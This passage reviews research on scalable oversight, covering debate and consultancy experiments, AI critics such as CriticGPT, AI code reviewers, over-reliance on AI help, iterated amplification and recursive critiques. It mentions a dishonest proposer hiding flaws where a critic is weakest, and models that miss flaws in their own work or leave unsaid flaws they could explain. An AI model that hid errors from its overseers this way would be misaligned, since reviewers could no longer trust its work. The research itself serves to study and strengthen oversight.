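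Recchia and colleagues compare their participants with someone who accepts every answer from GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so that person would have scored 75% without doing any research. Neither group of participants scored above 75% after about 16 hours of research per person.

Their preliminary experiment, described in detail in the paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), shows how people can do worse than this strategy. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. When asked directly beforehand, the model had chosen the right answer to three of each person's four questions, or 576 of 768 in total. People ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. Although they rejected right answers at a lower rate than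 wrong ones, there were three times as many right answers to reject.

As AI improves, it gets harder for a judge to be more accurate than someone who accepts every AI answer. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who overturns 30% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones will still score slightly lower than someone who accepts them all. A protocol that scores lower can still be useful if catching an error matters more than keeping a right answer. But if it scores higher, the judge's decisions add something to the AI's own.

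Half of the 192 people read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This is a debate with one turn per side and no replies. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, which is significantly better than the people who had not read both arguments but not significantly better than those who had. However, the main tests found no significant benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on questions that the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. Reading both arguments seems to have made people less deferential to the model, though their stated confidence was also less well calibrated.

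Recchia and colleagues also offer a new explanation for the success of the sandwiching study by Bowman's team, in which people who talked to a model answered factual questions better than either people or the model alone. They reanalysed the conversations and found that people took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The difference in turns fits their explanation, but it would also appear if people talked for longer about harder questions.

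Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model that chose its own answer. The studies of debates about COVID-19 and about unfamiliar technology did not test this, because both used consultants with assigned answers.

### Which limits an opponent relieved

In the two debate experiments with human judges, the judges gave a verdict before and after the debate, so we can use the published figures to calculate how often they corrected a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

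| Experiment | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did better than a single consultant because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. In both experiments, judges corrected no more of their mistakes with two debaters than with one consultant. Having an opponent therefore reduced people's tendency to give in to a persuasive adviser who is wrong. The value of this protection depends on how often advisers are wrong, which was about half the time in these experiments.

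Firm beliefs were harder to change. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those they held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence wrong answers, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. In Carro's experiment, judges who began with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

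There is also no good evidence that a critic makes up for a judge's lack of time. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes, and a debate in Carro's experiment could run to 600 words, far longer than the claim in dispute. Neither experiment varied how much time judges had. In the earlier reading experiments by Parrish's team, which set strict time limits, judges did no better with arguments from both sides than with the quoted evidence alone.

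## Written critiques for human reviewers

In the simplest arrangement with a critic, an AI lists what it thinks is wrong with an answer and a person decides what to do about it. Nobody replies to the critique, so the person has less to read than in a debate. Leaving out the reply may do little harm, since a single critique gives most of the benefit of debate when the judge is an AI, as discussed in a later section. Software companies already routinely use written critiques to review code.

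### Flaws in summaries

OpenAI tested the idea early, with models that are now long outdated. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was part of a video game.

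Labellers, whom OpenAI paid to write and rate text, looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts. In half the trials, they also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in nearly the same time. They found flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques and 78% with them.

Finding more flaws is only useful if they are real, and most of the extra ones were minor. The researchers therefore asked some labellers to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The labellers who wrote the flawed summaries also judged the other objections. With help, the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The share that were valid barely changed (73% and 71%), so the number of invalid objections also rose, from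 about 0.23 to 0.39.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy and took a person about ten minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people cannot check by themselves.

### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A critic is only useful if it can put into words what it knows about an answer. To find out how much their models left unsaid, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities:

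1. **Generating.** The model writes one answer, and the researchers measure its quality.
2. **Discriminating.** The model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The researchers keep the one with the lower estimate.
3. **Critiquing.** The model writes a critique of each of the two answers. A person judges how serious each valid objection is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

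Suppose 60% of single answers are flawless. Always choosing the better of two independent answers would then yield a flawless one 84% of the time. If discriminating reached 75% and critiquing only 68%, the model's estimates would contain information that its critiques left out.

On summaries, models were better at discriminating than at critiquing, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. The same was true of a logic puzzle in which every condition on a list must hold. On addition problems and reading tests, however, models were better at critiquing. This may be because a person discards invalid critiques, so a model can gain by raising objections it is unsure of.

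A model can detect a bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it, by noticing signs that tend to accompany flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often weak. That style is a reason to distrust the summary, but it doesn't give a judge a specific flaw to check. The critic in an obfuscated argument also cannot point to the error, in that case because the proposer has hidden it.

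Larger models also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Even when labellers had found a flaw, critics wrote a helpful critique less often if the summary came from a larger model. A better model avoids the obvious errors, so the ones that remain are subtler. If the same model writes and criticises the summary, it also has to find errors that it failed to avoid when writing.

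Larger models were still better at criticising their own work, because their ability to criticise grew faster than the difficulty of doing so. But Saunders and colleagues trained the models only to imitate people, not to earn high ratings. They saw no strong reason to expect the trend to hold in general, and did not know whether it would persist under reinforcement learning.

### A critic for code

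Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that reviews computer programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had to get around a difficulty with training a critic on human ratings, which is that raters may not know what is wrong with a program either. They solved it by having contractors insert the bugs:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as a reviewer would.
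2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered program, noting whether each one found the bug and whether it made false or trivial objections.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with the reward model.

Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

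McAleese and colleagues compared the AI's critiques with those of human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the AI's more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. The team considered them typical of the people who rate ChatGPT's code, not the best available.

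The difference between 80% and 63% is probably partly due to how the team chose the second set of bugs. That set contained only errors that a person had already caught, which made them easier for other people to catch.

CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a labeller had rated flawless, and people then reviewed the answers it flagged. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison may overstate CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

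### Missed flaws and false objections

A critic that makes more objections will catch more real bugs, but it will also raise more false or trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search over possible critiques. The critic had to quote part of the program and comment on it, and then do so again, while the reward model picked the most promising drafts to continue. This produced 28 critiques per program. The final choice was the one with the highest value of

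reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a score of 2.0, and another comments on five and has a score of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one does. The team could make critiques longer or shorter by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. It did not know which length would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each setting.

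Teams of a person and CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between thoroughness and avoiding false or trivial objections than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. Reviewers started with the AI's comments already filled in and mainly filtered them, often deleting some and keeping others unchanged. They added new comments less often. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer such objections, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

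OpenAI also said that people with CriticGPT's help gave better assessments than unaided people 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*. But every program in the main tests had a known bug, so the tests do not show how often spurious critiques would lead reviewers to reject correct programs. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved reviews would produce a better ChatGPT, and they warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. One response, covered in the next section, is to have another AI criticise the critique.

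### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

A person can filter out an AI's mistakes only by sometimes disagreeing with it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which kinds of help make people agree too readily. Participants decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed.

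The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of people nine kinds of help with low-confidence sentences. On the same 280, the results were as follows:

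| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Overall verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
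| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing people the AI's verdict with reasoning or a confidence score caused significant over-reliance. Showing them quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues suspect that the AI often found useful sources even when it reached the wrong verdict.

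The two opposing cases amount to a debate with one turn each and no replies. They prevented over-reliance but did not help, possibly because people ignored them. Parrish's team had likewise found that adding arguments from both sides to the evidence did not help.

In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full package with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone.

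A larger experiment found that help can make people copy an AI's mistakes even when they never see which answer it prefers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In another, an AI split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The results are majority votes of three people:

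| Accuracy | Candidate answers: without → with help | Split questions: without → with help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on questions the AI got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, but worse on those it got wrong. This trade-off is bad for oversight, since reviewers add most where the AI is wrong. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with split questions. When the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people seldom chose the right one, and did so only 11% of the time on a dataset of AI models' lies.

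The size of this effect is uncertain. Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational, and on two datasets the AI that helped people could not search the web, while the AI used for comparison could. On 12.7% of all questions, people without help were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried to predict when to trust the person instead of the AI, but this did not raise accuracy on average.

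Splitting a question into parts can also help people focus. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that splitting questions directed readers to the relevant passages of a story, even though the AI answered almost all the parts itself. In Shi's experiment, the AI filled in 96% of the parts on one dataset, so people had little to do except approve its answers.

Prompts that tell reviewers to think harder do not reliably make them more accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people checking AI-written plans for errors. They were most accurate when the prompts asked "what if" questions, but less accurate with prompts about the plan's assumptions than with no prompts.

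Reviewers who read the same critique may also come to think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to establish this effect, but if the effect is real, majority votes would be less reliable when reviewers share a critique.

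### What access to the code gives the critic

A critic reviewing code can get better evidence than quotations from the web, because it can run the program. Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which someone reviews before it becomes part of the program. OpenAI has an AI review every pull request in the company. By October 2025, the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

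Most earlier tools showed the AI only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct and still break something elsewhere. For instance, if the change alters what a function returns, a file that relies on the old result may fail. An AI that can read all the project's files can find that file. If it can also run the code, it can check whether the failure really happens before reporting it.

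OpenAI found that giving GPT-5 both abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, whereas CriticGPT's search could improve one only by worsening the other. Extra training for code review improved the results further. Trębacz and colleagues do not report results for each ability separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

Anthropic's reviewer works in a similar way. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, reading each change in the context of the whole codebase, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. They then try to check that each bug is real before reporting it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

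OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its rule is that a comment is worth making if

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

is positive, where *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If the bug would cost an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 22% chance of being right. If the bug would cost 10 minutes, the chance must be above 75%. A comment that saves only 2 minutes is never worth making, even if it is certainly right.

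When OpenAI uses an AI to check code during training, it makes the opposite choice and accepts more false alarms to catch more errors. This fits Elasky and colleagues' view that false acceptance is the worse error in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker might fail at both jobs.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Companies and researchers often judge these reviewers by how many of their comments lead to a change in the code. Independent studies have found much lower rates than OpenAI reports:

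| Source | Reviewer | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | AI tools | The merged code deals with the comment | 0.9–19.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Same | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | AI agents | The project adopts the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | People | Same | 56.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer | The author changes the code after the comment | 52.7% |

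Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied older tools on GitHub, many of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. To measure whether comments led to changes, they used one AI model to decide whether a comment made a specific suggestion and another to compare the reviewed file with the version that the project finally accepted. Comments from tools that reviewed particular lines led to changes more often (6.5–19.2%) than comments from tools that reviewed a whole file (0.9–4.2%). Short comments with code examples were also more likely to lead to changes.

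Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. They counted a comment as a suggestion only if it proposed replacement code. Projects adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from people. Developers therefore had to deal with or ignore about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended without a reply.

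OpenAI's higher rate may reflect a better reviewer that comments only when it is fairly sure. But the engineers using it work for the company that built it, and changing the code in response to a comment is a looser standard than adopting the exact suggestion. No study has compared the reviewers on the same pull requests with the same measure.

Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI code reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is a weak measure of accuracy, because engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The company also says that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many of the comments are correct.

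Developers can also adopt a suggestion that is wrong, or reject a correct one because the problem is too small to matter. In Zhong's data, adopted AI suggestions increased the length and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did.

AI review has not clearly eased the load on human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). The number of pull requests had also grown.

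People may also be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes made with AI and 46% for others. Over-reliance could explain the fall, but so could AI reviewers raising the same points first, or longer changes with more routine code. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

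### Flaws that nobody found

Acceptance rates don't measure what a reviewer missed. If an AI comments on ten real bugs and the author fixes all ten, the acceptance rate is 100% whether the program had ten bugs or a hundred. A reviewer can even raise its acceptance rate by commenting only on the most obvious errors.

OpenAI tested its reviewer on problems that developers had confirmed. Even with little compute, the reviewer found many of the serious ones. But the problems came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test leaves out any flaw that both the earlier reviewer and the developers missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to use the test to judge whether new comments are correct.

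In the same test, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in code by people. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems, although AI-written code could also be harder to review for other reasons. In ordinary use, authors changed the code after 46% of comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of comments on human ones. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. But problems that both Codex and the reviewer miss would not lower the rate for Codex's code, because the reviewer would not comment on them.

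This matters because self-review is common. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

A model may also fail to mention a flaw that it could explain. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five AI models wrote code prone to ten common kinds of failure and then reviewed it. They caught the critical problem only 13% of the time. One program resent failed requests after a fixed delay, so after an outage many users' computers would all try again at once and overload the service. The models called the logic sound. When the experimenter asked what would happen if 1,000 computers used the program simultaneously, they all explained the problem and how to fix it. But whoever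 asks that question has already guessed where the flaw is, so their correct answers are weak evidence of how well a model would review code without such a hint.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a reviewer misses by planting some, as both early OpenAI teams did, though planted flaws may differ from natural ones. They can also compare two reviewers who work independently. If an AI finds 20 bugs, a person finds 15 and they have 10 in common, then the AI found two thirds of the person's bugs. If it also found two thirds of all the bugs, there were 30 in total, and the two reviewers together missed five. This estimate of missed bugs is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones, which is likely when the person has read the AI's comments or when both reviewers are copies of one model.

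Some missed flaws show up later, when the program fails. OpenAI says fewer of its accepted pull requests now need a bug fix afterwards. That is better evidence than an acceptance rate, but the company published no figures and no comparison with similar code that the AI had not reviewed.

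## Amplification and critiques of critiques

The reviewers in the last section could read the whole summary or program they were checking. For work too large for one reader, researchers have proposed splitting the task among many helpers, using AI assistants to evaluate the next AI, and having critics check other critics. All three depend on many separate judgements being right.

### The amplification loop

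Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge. It works as a loop:

1. A person splits a question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the original question and the combined answer, so that it learns to give that answer without the split.
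5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the loop starts again.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, it can help the person answer slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

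One example is a person comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn these too.

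Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. This problem can be split into smaller ones, because 20 shuffles are 10 shuffles done twice. A simple program split the problems instead of a person. The model learned almost as fast as it would have from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. However, the program always split the problems correctly, and the smallest questions always got correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split real tasks.

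### Where a critic comes in

The basic amplification loop has no critic. A separate copy of the model answers each small question and, unlike a debater, isn't rewarded for finding another copy's mistakes. A critic takes part only if the person asks for one, as with the question about what could go wrong with each transport design.

The split can also include checks. In a toy problem about the shortest route through a network, the program tested whether the proposed first stop was next to the starting point and, if it wasn't, returned a question mark instead of a distance. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a further role for a critic, in which the person uses the current model's help to inspect the model itself as it changes during training.

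Critics are more central to recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a month later. The AI in training does the whole task, and the person splits up the evaluation. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so one AI assistant summarises the plot, another checks the spelling, and others assess the characters and the prose. The person uses their help to rate the novel. A reward model learns to predict these ratings and is used to train the AI that writes the novel. The assistants were themselves trained this way earlier, on their own, simpler tasks. Once the new AI is good enough, it can help evaluate the next one.

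The list of checks has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, the author could earn a high rating by plagiarism. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to split the evaluation and another criticise the proposal for leaving something out.

A critic can find only the flaws that are visible in the part of the work it sees. If it reads only chapter 12, it can find a spelling mistake there but not a contradiction with chapter 3. Seeing only the list of checks, it can notice that the list omits a plagiarism check, but it can't tell that the spelling check was careless. The person may also see only part of the work. In Christiano and colleagues' design, someone asking about the risks in a hundred-page document might look at only small pieces of it. Two conflicting passages will then go unnoticed unless somebody asks a question that brings them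 together.

### How missed flaws add up

Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of one AI would lead to larger mistakes in the next. A simple calculation shows why this matters even within a single task. Suppose a task has *n* parts with one flaw in each, and the critic misses each flaw with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − (1 − *m*)*^n*:

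| Parts | Critic misses 1% | Critic misses 5% | Critic misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

To keep this chance below 5% for 100 parts, the critic could miss only about one flaw in 2,000. Most parts of a real task may have no flaws, which would lower the chance. If only a tenth of the parts have a flaw, a critic that misses 10% of flaws lets one through in 1% of parts. The first column then applies, and the chance of missing at least one flaw across 100 parts is still 63%.

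Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. If a task has 100 flaws and the critic's miss rate is 5%, it misses five on average, whether or not its misses are independent. If they are independent, it will almost always miss a few. If they are perfectly linked, it finds every flaw in 95% of tasks and none in the other 5%, so failures are rarer but much worse.

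A second critic also helps less when its misses are linked to the first critic's. If two critics each miss 5% of flaws independently, both miss only 0.25%, which cuts the chance of missing at least one flaw in 100 parts from 99.4% to 22%. If the second critic always misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at 99.4%.

The formula also assumes that flaws are randomly distributed, whereas a dishonest proposer would put them where the critic is weakest, as in an obfuscated argument. It leaves out contradictions between parts, which a critic checking a single part cannot detect. On the other hand, it counts every missed flaw as equally serious, but a stable argument, which prover-estimator debate requires, can still hold with a few flaws.

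### Ought's experiments with people

Between 2018 and 2020, the nonprofit research organisation Ought published several experiments on splitting tasks among people. In late 2018, it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and each person had about 90 seconds for one part. Ought (2018) reported that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

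Programmers did no better when they worked one after another. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 volunteers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then passed their notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent about 48 hours in total and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Everyone could read the code, but ten minutes was too short to understand it and find the mistake. Goldhaber and Evans drew few conclusions, because most players were new to the format and the experiment did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone.

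In 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of evaluating them. Producing any interesting answer this way had taken far too many steps, and if experts can already give good answers, people only need to check them. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge then used the same process to decide which answer was honest.

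Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reported that the method had not yet proved reliable. Ought had hoped players would find good ways to question the experts, but many of their tactics worked only for these rules and this kind of text. The questions also multiplied. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 smaller questions over more than two months, and the first judge still had no answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which is how debate keeps an argument short.

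The last experiment, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested arguments that were already complete. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert, acting as critic, chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step doubtful, the whole argument failed.

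The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the cut-off for a doubtful step after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% and 55% with two other cut-offs it tried. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. When judges saw the claim with a few quotations but no smaller claims, accuracy was 65%, too close to 69% to show that splitting the claim helped.

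If one doubtful step is enough to reject an argument, false alarms add up as missed flaws do. Judges who wrongly doubt 20% of sound steps will reject 59% of sound arguments with four steps. Ought's arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and the method rejected 58% of the true claims. The match may be a coincidence, since Ought traced many of the wrong rejections to mistakes by the experts who had built the arguments.

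The critic struggled mainly because it had read the whole review but could reply only with short quotations, which cannot show that something is missing. In one argument, the expert claimed that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The quotations showed only that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading. The reviewer actually valued its artistic treatment of history, but the critic could not point this out. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under a laxer cut-off and found that missing evidence had contributed to eight of these errors. It proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words but did not test the idea.

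Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters (Ought, 2020). *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still described debate, splitting up tasks and splitting up evaluation as unproven. The experiments had shown that splitting was slow and that people judged single steps inconsistently. They were too small and changed too much to show whether trained people, or AI models that work much faster, could do better.

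### Whether critiques are easier to judge than answers

Recursive reward modelling relies on the assumption that work is easier to evaluate than to do. Leike and colleagues noted that this can fail for a bare yes-or-no answer, which may take as much work to check as to produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extended the assumption to critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of critiques is easier still, and so on.

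They tested this with 32 university graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. Still others read two of these critiques, along with the original answers, and did the same. Each person had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people usually took less time. But a critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it uses five people's work. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote of three critiques of the same two answers, which also takes five people:

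| Questions | Single answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The last two columns differ by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The first critique clearly helped people, but most of the benefit of the next level could come from having more people work on the question. The researchers added a third level on two of the sets and did not try a fourth. With the third level, people got four more questions right in English and two more in mathematics.

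The researchers then gave the same people harder questions, with answers and critiques by two AI models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Here the third level usually did not help:

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
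| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The large gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Most later changes amounted to only a few questions and could be due to chance. In three of the four cases, accuracy peaked when people judged the AI's critiques and fell at the next level.

People did add something to the AI's own judgement. The researchers also measured how accurately each of the two models judged pairs of answers or critiques itself, in both subjects. People who judged the same kind of material were more accurate than the model in six of the eight comparisons. However, the researchers had left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors that a model makes every time, which are the ones a critic from the same model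 is most likely to miss.

Models that judged their own critiques gained little. On difficult mathematics problems, one Qwen model's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with a first critique, and then only to 35.2% and 35.9% at the next two levels of critique. On a test of common misconceptions, its accuracy rose from 25.7% to 39.6% and then fell slightly.

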